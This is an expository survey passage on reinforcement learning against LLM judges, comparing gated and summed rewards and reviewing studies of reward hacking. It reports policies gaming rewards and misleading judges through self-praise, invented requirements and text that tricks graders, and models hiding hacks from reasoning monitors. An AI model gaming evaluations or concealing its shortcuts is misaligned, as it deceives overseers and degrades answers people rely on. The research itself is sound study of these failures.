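Richness and conciseness are harder to improve together because an answer that covers more ground tends to be wordier. Early in training, the comparison models became less concise as they became richer. A GRPO model rewarded by the trained judge, not shown in the table, had the highest richness score, 0.984, but a usability score of only 0.845. The gated model scored 0.983 for richness and 0.910 for usability. Wu and colleagues report that its bottom-line scores rose first and its richness improved only after those had settled. The gate can't directly control the trade-off between richness and conciseness, because both are part of U. The balance between them depends mainly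 on the weights within U and, to some extent, on the bottom-line limit on length.

The scores in the table come from the same reward system that trained the models, so some of the improvement may reflect the judges' biases. For example, the gated model lost less than 2% of the available points on hallucination, although the judges' claim checks disagreed with experts on 8% of the test answers. A model could not easily score that high if the judges wrongly flagged 8% of sound answers. Most of the judges' mistakes may be missed hallucinations, or the model may have learned to write answers that the judges pass. In either case, the score would leave out some errors.

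A blind test with human experts is better evidence. The experts compared SearchLLM's answers to 1,000 queries with those of representative alternatives, considering factual consistency, safety, richness, conciseness and logic. SearchLLM won significantly more often. The reward system wasn't involved in the experts' decisions, so the improvement wasn't limited to tricks that work only on DeepSeek-R1. But the experts looked for many of the same qualities that the LLM judges had been calibrated to reward, so errors that experts tend to overlook could have passed both tests.

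### When a weighted sum fails

Adding scores together can go badly wrong, as experiments on mathematics problems show. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) gave a model one reward for correct answers and a secondary reward for answers shorter than 200 tokens, and combined the two in several ways. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters.

| Reward | Problems solved within four attempts | Average length in tokens |
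|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Sum with equal weights | 22.0% | 9 |
| Sum with weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
| Reward only if both correct and short | 21.9% | 9 |
| Gate on correctness | 58.1% | 175 |

With either sum, the model stopped working through the problems and just guessed. With the gate, a correct short answer earned 1, a correct long answer 0.5 and a wrong answer 0. The model learned to solve problems in fewer words and lost only about 5 percentage points of accuracy.

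Reducing the weight on brevity to 0.1 didn't help. If none of the answers to a hard problem is correct, the only rewards in the group are 0 and 0.1, and under GRPO that small gap has the same effect as a large one, as with the small reward for declining to answer. In another experiment, the secondary reward went to any answer that was a negative number, although few of the problems had negative solutions. A model with 1.7 billion parameters ended up giving almost only negative answers at every weight tested from 0.1 to 0.5. The larger Qwen3-4B stayed accurate at 0.1, so a weight that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

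If B and U in RedNote's formula could each be only 0 or 1, multiplying them would give the rule that rewards only correct short answers. Under that rule, a correct but long solution earns nothing, which probably explains why the model never learned to solve problems at length. RedNote's formula avoids this problem because U averages eleven scores and is rarely close to 0. In the invented example, the plain but accurate answer still earned 0.40.

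RedNote's summed reward did fairly well, even though other sums failed badly. Li and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of GRPO, that treating two rewards equally leads a policy to favor the secondary one when it is easier to earn. For example, a short guess is much easier to write than a correct solution. RedNote's model started in the opposite position. After SFT, it already scored about 0.92 or higher on all three bottom-line groups, but only 0.79 on usability and 0.58 on the use of evidence. The policy therefore had less to gain by sacrificing accuracy, which was already among the easier points to earn.

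### When citations crowd out correct answers

When models are trained to answer questions with citations, the citation reward may be easier to increase than the correctness reward. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained two models to answer questions from three retrieved passages. Automatic evaluators scored correctness and citation quality, and the reward weighted the two equally. The table shows results, out of 100, on ELI5, a set of questions that ask for explanations. The last row shows results for a method that adjusts the reward weights during training.

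| Training reward | Llama 3.1 8B, correctness | Llama 3.1 8B, citations | Qwen3-4B, correctness | Qwen3-4B, citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 21.7 | 38.9 | 22.2 | 39.0 |
| Equal weights | 14.8 | 71.7 | 18.0 | 44.6 |
| Adjusted weights | 65.3 | 77.0 | 23.5 | 59.5 |

With equal weights, Llama's correctness fell by 7 points while its citation score rose by 33. The average of the two rose by 13 points, so a developer who watched only the combined score would have seen a large improvement. On ASQA, a set of factual questions, both scores rose for both models, so whether correctness falls depends on the questions as well as the formula for combining the scores.

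The adjusted weights shift towards whichever score is low, unstable or no longer improving. Training with them made Llama's correctness on ELI5 much higher but Qwen's barely higher. Unlike a gate, this method doesn't require developers to decide in advance which quality matters most, but a high citation score can still make up for a wrong answer.

### How strict should a gate be?

Some researchers use stricter gates than RedNote's, so one serious failure cancels the reward no matter how many other checks there are. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on questions about images and labelled each criterion as essential or additional. An answer gets no reward if it scores below half marks on one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *CARE* (2026) also sets the reward to zero when an answer breaks any of the rules added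 to stop reward hacking.

A strict gate makes the judge's false alarms much more harmful. Suppose each of nine checks passes a faultless answer 92% of the time. If the errors are independent, the answer passes all nine only 47% of the time, so more than half of faultless answers get no reward. With RedNote's softer gate, one false alarm cuts a faultless answer's reward by 40%. That is still a large penalty, but the answer may score higher than worse ones in its group.

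Developers also have to choose what the gate protects. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training models with reinforcement learning, describes replacing a sum with this reward:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × extras

F1 measures how well the answer matches a known correct one. The extras include a bonus for grounding in the sources and penalties for cost and redundancy. σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. A completely wrong answer gets no bonus for good grounding. The extras count at 17% of their value when F1 is 0.3 and at 73% when F1 is 1.

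Grounding is a bonus in this formula, but at RedNote it is part of the gate. Most search queries don't have a known answer to compare with, so RedNote's gate has to rely on what its judges can check. If the judges regularly miss a kind of error, answers with that error can pass the gate.

### Live tests at RedNote and WeChat

RedNote tested SearchLLM on live traffic against the SFT model already in use. It assigned users at random to groups, each with 10% of the traffic, and ran all the versions over the same period. RedNote's "valid consumption rate", the share of sessions in which the user spent more than five seconds on the answer, rose by 1.03%. The rate at which users immediately searched again with a reworded query fell by 2.81%. Users also skipped fewer answers in under 1.5 seconds. All the changes were statistically significant.

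These are relative changes. If 60% of sessions had passed the five-second mark before, for example, the new rate would be about 60.6%, or roughly 600 more sessions per 100,000. Daily human checks of sampled answers found that serious failures, such as obvious hallucinations and safety risks, stayed minimal. The researchers also report that the model did well on a few subject areas they had left out of the training data.

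In the test, the whole training process improved how people responded to the product, though reading time and repeat searches don't measure whether the answers were correct. The test also doesn't show how much the gate contributed. Unlike the SFT model, SearchLLM had gone through reinforcement learning on 500,000 examples with calibrated judges, and a weighted sum of the same scores might have produced much of the gain. RedNote would need to compare the gated model with the weighted-sum model on live traffic to measure the gate's effect.

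WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, also uses judge scores to train the model that writes its AI search answers, but without a gate. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) describes how one model reads several answers to a query and writes a rubric of yes-or-no items, each with a weight from 1 to 5. Another model checks each answer against the items, and the answer's score is a weighted sum of the results. No single item can disqualify an answer, so an answer with a made-up fact can lose 5 points for it and still make them up on several items with lower weights.

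The rubric writer is also trained. It earns a reward for items that some answers meet and others don't, much like the criteria DR Tulu keeps. It also earns a reward when its rubric correctly ranks a separate set of answers whose order of quality is known. This second reward is meant to discourage items that are trivial or that favor the worse answers.

In live tests against WeChat's previous model, the new one significantly increased total searches, time spent and positive user actions. The researchers don't give the size of the gains, but the model now writes all of WeChat's AI search answers, handling tens of millions of requests a day. A gate therefore doesn't seem necessary to beat an earlier model with real users. The results don't show which company's reward works better, because the two companies had different products, earlier models and measures of success. WeChat counted an increase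 in searches as an improvement, while RedNote wanted fewer repeat searches.

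## What happens when a model is trained hard against a judge?

SearchLLM did better with human experts and real users as well as with its own judges, so training on judge scores can produce real improvements. But the risk that a model will exploit the judge's errors grows as training continues, because once it has made the easy improvements, exploiting those errors may be the easiest way to raise its score further.

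### Noise averages out, but bias doesn't

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias in the judge's scores comes from its consistent preferences, for example for long answers, flattery or claims that the answer is good. Noise is random error. By one definition, reward hacking occurs when the average bias in the policy's scores rises while the true quality of its answers stays flat or falls.

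Suppose a judge adds 0.05 to the score of any answer to the lawn query that ends with a statement that it is complete and fully sourced. Each score also has a random error of about 0.2. The policy generates eight equally good answers, four with that ending and four without. The random error in the difference between the two averages is about 0.14, which is large enough to obscure the bonus. Averaged over 1,000 such groups, the error shrinks to about 0.0045, while the bonus stays at 0.05. DR Tulu's training used 32 questions per step, so it would get through 1,000 groups in about 31 steps.

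When a judge gives higher scores to answers with a particular ending, each update makes that ending slightly more common, without the policy having to model what the judge rewards. Once every answer in a group has the ending, the bonus for it cancels out under GRPO, but nothing in the reward then discourages it.

### How true quality rises and then falls

Researchers had often seen the effect of Goodhart's law in language models, but measuring it takes a large number of human labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided the need for those labels by using a model in place of people.

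The researchers treated the scores of one reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model, as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each small model and used the gold model to measure whether the responses were getting better.

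At first the gold score rose along with the small model's score. Later it fell, although the small model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. They found that the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, which they measured as d, the square root of the KL divergence. The curve was different for the two ways of optimising:

Best-of-n sampling: gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d)

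Reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. A larger α means a faster gain at the start, and a larger β means an earlier and steeper decline. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the first formula gives a gain for any number of answers. This table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25:

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gain in gold score |
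|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, choosing among 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing among 16. The decline is slow because the distance grows very little as the number of answers increases. Reinforcement learning can move much further because each update starts from the policy the last one produced. According to the formula for reinforcement learning, all the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the distance at which quality peaked, and beyond that the policy is worse than before training.

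Larger reward models and more training pairs raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation. A larger policy started with better answers and gained less, but its gold score peaked at about the same distance as a smaller one's. The KL penalty described earlier had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training sooner. It didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings.

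Random error alone can't explain the decline. If the small model's score were the gold score plus independent random error, choosing higher-scoring answers would still improve true quality, but by less than the scores suggest. If quality and error were both normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of score would bring half a point of real improvement on average. Quality falls only if the errors get worse as the policy changes.

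Gao and colleagues think this happens mainly because the policy starts writing answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model that has learned to score longer answers higher may keep doing so however long the answers get, and the policy will then write answers far longer than any in that data.

### What carries over to prompted judges

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports similar curves for DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's comparisons to measure quality. The formula for reinforcement learning also fits these curves. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

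*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a new formula that includes the amount of preference data used to train the reward model. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

Many answer products use a prompted general-purpose model as the judge, which these formulas don't directly describe. A prompted judge hasn't been fitted to a known set of preference pairs, so its developers can't predict how far the policy can move before quality peaks. Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might not hold if a policy became able to manipulate whatever was scoring it, which they thought their own models were too weak to do.

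The general problem does carry over. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the same design with LLM judges. The gold judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to general requests from 0 to 9. In one test, where the training judge was an unmodified Qwen3-4B with a prompt, the training judge's scores for the policies rose quickly, but the gold judge's scores rose only a little.

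### Ordinary judges and reasoning judges

For their main experiments, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on the gold judge's scores. Some became ordinary judges, which return only a score. Others, of up to 8 billion parameters, became reasoning judges, which learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and write out their own before scoring an answer. The researchers then used GRPO to train three small policies for up to 1,200 steps.

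Every policy trained with an ordinary judge ended up reward hacking. Most reached the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the gold judge rose and then dropped. Larger judges delayed the drop and led to a higher peak. A KL penalty didn't prevent the drop at any of the four strengths tested, and neither did giving the training judge a rubric that the gold judge had written for each request.

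The policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters looked much better. Their gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then shot up and stayed high. (With the smallest reasoning judge, gold scores still fell, though less than with an ordinary judge of the same size.)

A Llama 3.1 8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge got its high gold scores by misleading the gold judge, not by giving better answers. The researchers read more than 100 of its answers and found the same strategy throughout. The answers failed to do what the user had asked and included text that led the gold judge to approve them. The gold judge's prompt already warned about answers written to trick it into giving high scores. The researchers rewrote the prompt several times to target this strategy, but the strategy still worked.

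The strategy also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. The table shows the scores of two Llama 3.1 8B policies and some much stronger models. One policy was trained with a judge that scored single answers, and the other with a judge that compared pairs.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
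|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained by comparing pairs | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained by scoring single answers | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.2% | 27.4% |

The policy trained by comparing pairs also used deceptive text. For example, it made up extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's. The two other policies, both Qwen models, scored lower on the benchmark, so the result may depend on the starting model.

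Developers usually test a judge by measuring its agreement with a gold judge on a fixed set of answers, but this agreement poorly predicted what happened in training. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the ordinary 14-billion-parameter judge scored 0.88 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge 0.86. Yet gold scores collapsed with the ordinary judge and rose with the reasoning judge. With rubrics, the ordinary judge's agreement rose to 0.90, but gold scores still collapsed. The high agreement rates reported for the judges in search training are therefore weak evidence of how reliable those judges remain once a policy trains against them.

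Policies earned high gold scores only when the training judge had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without this imitation, the policies again raised the training judge's score while their gold scores fell. One explanation is that a judge that learns to reason like the gold judge also learns its blind spots, so an answer that fools one will fool the other. If so, evaluating with a stronger but closely related judge could miss exactly the errors that the policy learned to exploit.

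None of the requests came with retrieved pages. A judge that checks each claim against a source might be harder to fool in this way, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Adding a bias on purpose

In an ordinary training run, a judge has many biases at once and nobody knows the true quality of the answers, so it's hard to say when hacking starts or what caused it. Wang and colleagues made both visible by adding a known bias to the reward:

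training reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

One LLM judge gave the clean score, which stood in for true quality. Another checked for a particular feature, and the bonus was 1 if the answer had it and 0 if it didn't. Each run used one of four features: certain words, a fixed three-part structure, a warm closing phrase, or praise for the answer itself. The closing phrases resemble flattery, and self-praise is a form of self-certification. No bonus directly rewarded length.

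The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on two tasks: following detailed instructions and answering medical questions. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. The researchers dated the start of hacking to the step at which the training reward had diverged from the clean score and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers.

The table also shows an odds ratio, calculated from the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. It is above 1 if the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones, and below 1 if it was less common.

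| Task | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Closing phrase | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Three-part structure | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Hacking generally began later when the feature was less common in good answers. Self-praise appeared mostly in bad answers at first, so the clean part of the reward discouraged it, and the policy took more than 400 steps to learn to exploit self-praise. A developer who tested the judge with a 300-step pilot would have missed the hacking in both self-praise runs.

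Hacking never appeared in the two remaining runs. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy rarely wrote closing phrases when following instructions, or the three-part structure when answering medical questions. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy sometimes writes, so a judge's bias that goes unexploited for a long time can still become a problem in a longer run.

Once hacking had begun, it usually spread quickly. The exception was the three-part structure, which Qwen3-4B was less reliable at producing. When the researchers directly asked for each feature, the model produced the structure in 66% of attempts and each of the other features in at least 95%. This suggests that a more capable policy could exploit complicated biases faster.

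The researchers also tested the models on separate benchmarks for the two tasks. A dash marks a run in which no hacking appeared.

| Training reward | Instructions | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for a closing phrase | – | 43.2 |
| Bonus for a three-part structure | 27.3 | – |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

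All three hacked models followed instructions less well than the untrained model. On medical questions, the bonuses for words and closing phrases prevented most of the improvement the model would otherwise have made, but only self-praise left it worse than before training. Self-praise did the most damage on both tasks, although it took the longest to appear.

A developer who looked only at a general benchmark could have missed the problem. On Arena-Hard, which also uses an LLM judge, the model that had learned to praise its own answers to instructions scored 10.5, the untrained model scored 10.3, and the model trained on the clean score scored 8.5. These differences are small, but they give no reason to prefer the cleanly trained model.

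### Finding hacking in the training logs

A developer of a real product has no clean score to compare with, so Wang and colleagues tested whether an LLM agent could find the start of hacking without one. The agent had access to the task's prompts and rubrics, the policy's answers and the overall training scores. It compared answers from early and late in training, guessed what shortcut the policy might be using, and counted how often it appeared. Then it searched the training steps in between to find when the policy began relying on it. In one run, the agent reported that the policy was filling its answers with the word "empower".

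The agent found the hacking in all six runs, and its best version was off by an average of 20 steps. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, was off by an average of 33 steps when it ran on the same language model and 46 on Claude Opus. A simpler monitor read the policy's reasoning and answers at 16 points in training, judging each point separately. It missed the hacking in three of the six runs, and still missed three when it was shown the scores.

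A single answer that ends with a reassuring phrase looks harmless, so the problem is visible only when answers are compared over time and such endings become much more common. But the test was easier than a real investigation because each run had a single strong bias. All six runs also contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm about a healthy run.

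### When training puts pressure on written reasoning

Developers can also look for hacking in the reasoning a model writes before its answer, but that evidence becomes less reliable if training puts pressure on the reasoning itself. Google estimated the size of this effect from a small training run.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the model used terms related to hacking 61% less often, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of hacks also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure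 on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

The run wasn't part of any production model, but a search product could have the same problem. RedNote's judges, for example, score SearchLLM's intent plan along with its answer. If a judge penalized plans that revealed a shortcut, such as relying on a single source, the policy might learn to write a better-looking plan and take the shortcut anyway.

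## Is the fault in the judge or in the criteria it is given?

A judge with a rubric can credit an answer with something it doesn't contain, and a better judge would fix that. But a judge can also apply every criterion correctly and still reward a bad answer if the criteria leave out what matters. In that case the developer needs a better rubric. Wang and colleagues added biases to the judge and kept the criteria fixed, so their experiments show that a faulty judge is enough to cause reward hacking, but not how much hacking would remain with a good judge.

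*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, May 2026) tried to measure both faults. The researchers, at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, trained the same model with a weak judge and a strong one, then checked the results with judges that were not used in the training.

### Two judges and a panel

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, in four runs, two on 12,519 medical questions and two on 19,806 science questions. The rubrics came from *RubricHub* (2026), an automatically generated collection of about 110,000 questions with rubrics. Its medical rubrics average more than 30 criteria each. For each subject, one run used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge and the other used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same.

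The reference evaluation, a more trusted assessment not used in training, came from a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel marked the same answers as the training judge, using the same criteria and scoring formula. Any difference between their scores therefore came from the judges, not the rubric.

To follow the judge's errors over time, the researchers compared the policy's answers every 25 training steps. They looked at criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had marked as unmet at the previous check, and calculated:

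Exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the judge newly credits an answer to the lawn query with naming a herbicide (weight 5), warning about hot weather (3) and suggesting a soil test (2). If all three panel judges find no warning in the answer, the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. If only two of them reject the warning, the rate is 0, because a credit counts as wrong only when all three reject it.

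| Training judge and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

An agreement rate of 82.9% is compatible with 39% of new credits being wrong, because most criteria are unmet at first, which leaves many chances for false credits. In medicine, the untrained model's answers met roughly 25 of every 100 criteria. GPT-4o-mini missed about 7 of those and wrongly credited about 10 of the other 75. So about 10 of its 28 credits, or 36%, were wrong before training had changed anything.

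Part of the later rise in the exploitation rate may come from slower real improvement. If the judge's random errors produce 100 wrong new credits at every check and real improvements produce 156 correct ones, the rate is 39%. If the correct credits then fall to 54, the rate rises to 65%, even though the policy is exploiting the judge no more than before. The scores are better evidence of exploitation. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising to the end of training, while the panel's score in medicine rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 and then fell to 0.36.

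The same pattern appeared in answers to questions from HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians. With the weak judge, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. The exploitation rate also rose by about 25 points when the trained model was larger, with 14 or 32 billion parameters.

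The panel can also be wrong. On a separate set of answers marked by medical and science experts, the panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, where 100 is perfect agreement with the experts. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge, scored about 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored about 75. The strong judge therefore agreed with the experts about as closely as the panel did, so some of the 15% to 28% of credits that the panel rejected may have been correct. The researchers ran each setting only once, so small differences between runs could be chance.

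### Three kinds of judging error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs. GPT-5.4 described why each happened, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups. The examples here are invented.

| Error | Share | Criterion | What the answer says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36.0% | Says when to spray and how long to keep pets off the grass | Spray in autumn |
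| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Warns against spraying in hot weather | Spray in autumn |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Names a herbicide that spares grass | Use a strong weedkiller |

The mistake in the last example could kill someone's lawn, because many strong weedkillers also kill grass. GPT-4o made the same kind of mistake with citations in the TREC comparison.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training. Clearer instructions might not help much with the most common error, because the prompt already told the judges to mark a criterion as unmet if any part was missing, except for lists of examples, and they still accepted partial answers. Splitting a compound criterion into separate ones should help more, because a judge then can't give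 full credit for half the content.

### Knowing when to stop

A developer who trains with a weak judge would like to stop at about the point where the panel's score peaks. The training judge's score keeps rising past that point, so the developer can't use it to decide when to stop. Running the panel takes three calls to expensive models for every answer. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs no judge, which they call the self-internalization gap.

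The idea is to compare how the policy writes with and without the rubric in front of it. The researchers put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write 10 answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how likely the same policy would have been to write those answers without the rubric:

Gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

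The gap is normally negative, because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric. If the averages are −1.0 without it and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.4, which means each token is typically about two-thirds as likely without the rubric (e^−0.4 = 0.67). If training raises the first average to −0.7 and the second stays the same, the gap shrinks to −0.1, which means the policy now writes without the rubric much as it would with it.

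This works because the model is already good at meeting criteria included in its prompt. Before any training, Qwen2.5-7B's medical answers scored 0.75 with the panel when the prompt included the rubric and 0.25 when it didn't. The answers it writes with the rubric are therefore a good standard for measuring progress, and their scores stayed high throughout training.

In all four runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. With the weak judge, the gap and the panel's score both stopped improving partway through training, so a developer could have used the gap to choose a checkpoint. In the medical runs with the weak judge, across three policy sizes, choosing by the gap gave up at most 0.13% in the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when choosing by the training judge. The benefit in quality was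 small, but stopping early also saves computing time.

Some of the same researchers later turned this comparison into a training method. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026), the policy writes an answer without the rubric. A frozen copy of the original model, with the rubric in its prompt, then reads the answer and computes its own probabilities for each next token. Training moves the policy's probabilities towards the copy's, so every token gets its own feedback and no judge scores the answer.

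Across four models, the new method raised medical scores by an average of 6.1 points, compared with 5.9 for GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In science, the gains were 4.9 and 4.5 points. GRPO needed about a million calls to the judge for the medical questions and 1.6 million for the science ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, the new method also reached its best scores with answers about half as long. However, GRPO outperformed it in some settings when the judge was stronger. The evaluations also all used rubrics, and a model trained with the new method will still learn the wrong things if its rubric rewards them.

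### When a good judge rewards a worse answer

To look for faults in the criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original medical model's answers to 500 questions with those of the model trained with the strong judge. The panel of three judges assessed each pair twice, once with the rubric and once without it. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. Both methods produced a clear winner on 432 questions, and on 304 of these the panel chose the trained model with the rubric and the original without it.

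The judges without the rubric also rated several qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were more complete but worse in every other way. They were nearly three times as long, at about 5,800 characters instead of 2,100. The self-internalization gap did not show this decline, because it measures progress towards the rubric, and it kept improving to the end of this run.

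The instructions for judging without a rubric put longer answers at a disadvantage. Judges had to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer, and to rate correctness by the number of errors, not the share of claims that were wrong. As answers met more of the rubric during training, they made more claims and more false ones, but the share of false claims barely changed. The model seems to have become less correct mainly because it made more claims. The additional false claims still matter, since a reader may act on any of them, but this is a different fault from getting a larger share of claims wrong.

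Comparing the four runs shows roughly how much each fault contributed. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Replacing the weak judge therefore removed about 58% of the loss in medicine and 81% in science. The criteria can't explain all of the remaining loss, because the strong judge made mistakes too.

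### Criteria that reward adding things

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the criteria favored long answers because most reward an answer for containing something. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria into two main groups. Presence criteria reward an answer for including a fact, a list, a disclaimer or a style of presentation. Absence criteria reward it for avoiding errors or unwanted content, such as invented eligibility rules.

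Presence criteria held 90.2% of the weight, absence criteria held 8.6%, and the remaining 1.2% fit neither group. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share met rose most for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, but the judges without a rubric rated the answers slightly less safe than before. A model can add "see a doctor" to any answer without making the rest of its advice safer.

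Rubrics end up this way because someone writing one for the lawn query can list the five things a good answer should mention, but can't list every false or useless sentence a model might write. The policy then gains from each extra point it covers and loses little for a mistake.

This account fits the results, but the study doesn't prove it, because the researchers never changed the balance of the criteria and trained again. Absence criteria hold 22.5% of the weight in HealthBench, and the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points on its questions. That doesn't show whether a more balanced rubric prevents the damage, because it was the same trained model answering different questions, not a model trained on a more balanced rubric.

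The study also had no search task. In search, nugget recall consists entirely of presence criteria, so training a policy on it alone also rewards adding more and more material. But a judge with the retrieved pages can check whether they support each claim, which makes errors easier to penalize than in a medical answer written from memory. RedNote's reward includes several absence criteria, such as a check for unsupported claims, and its trained model did better with human experts. That is consistent with the explanation, though RedNote's system differed from Scale AI's in many other ways.

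### Adding up the criteria

A rubric can also contain the right criteria but combine them badly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that the usual weighted sum, which lets easy points make up for a serious fault, is the main cause of the damage in medicine. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, a model trained this way replied with more than 10,000 characters. The reply failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the advice to seek care.

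The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical questions and scored it on HealthBench in two ways. One score used detailed criteria for each question, similar to those in training. The other used criteria that physicians had agreed on, which mostly concern whether the answer gets the main decision right.

They then kept the wording of the criteria but changed how the reward combined them. In one version, they grouped related criteria, and an answer earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group. Suppose a lawn rubric has four equally weighted criteria. One group contains naming the right herbicide and giving the hot-weather warning, and the other contains mowing high and testing the soil. An answer that omits only the warning scores 0.75 when the criteria are summed but 0.5 when they are grouped, because naming the herbicide earns nothing without the warning.

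| Reward used in training | Detailed criteria | Physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

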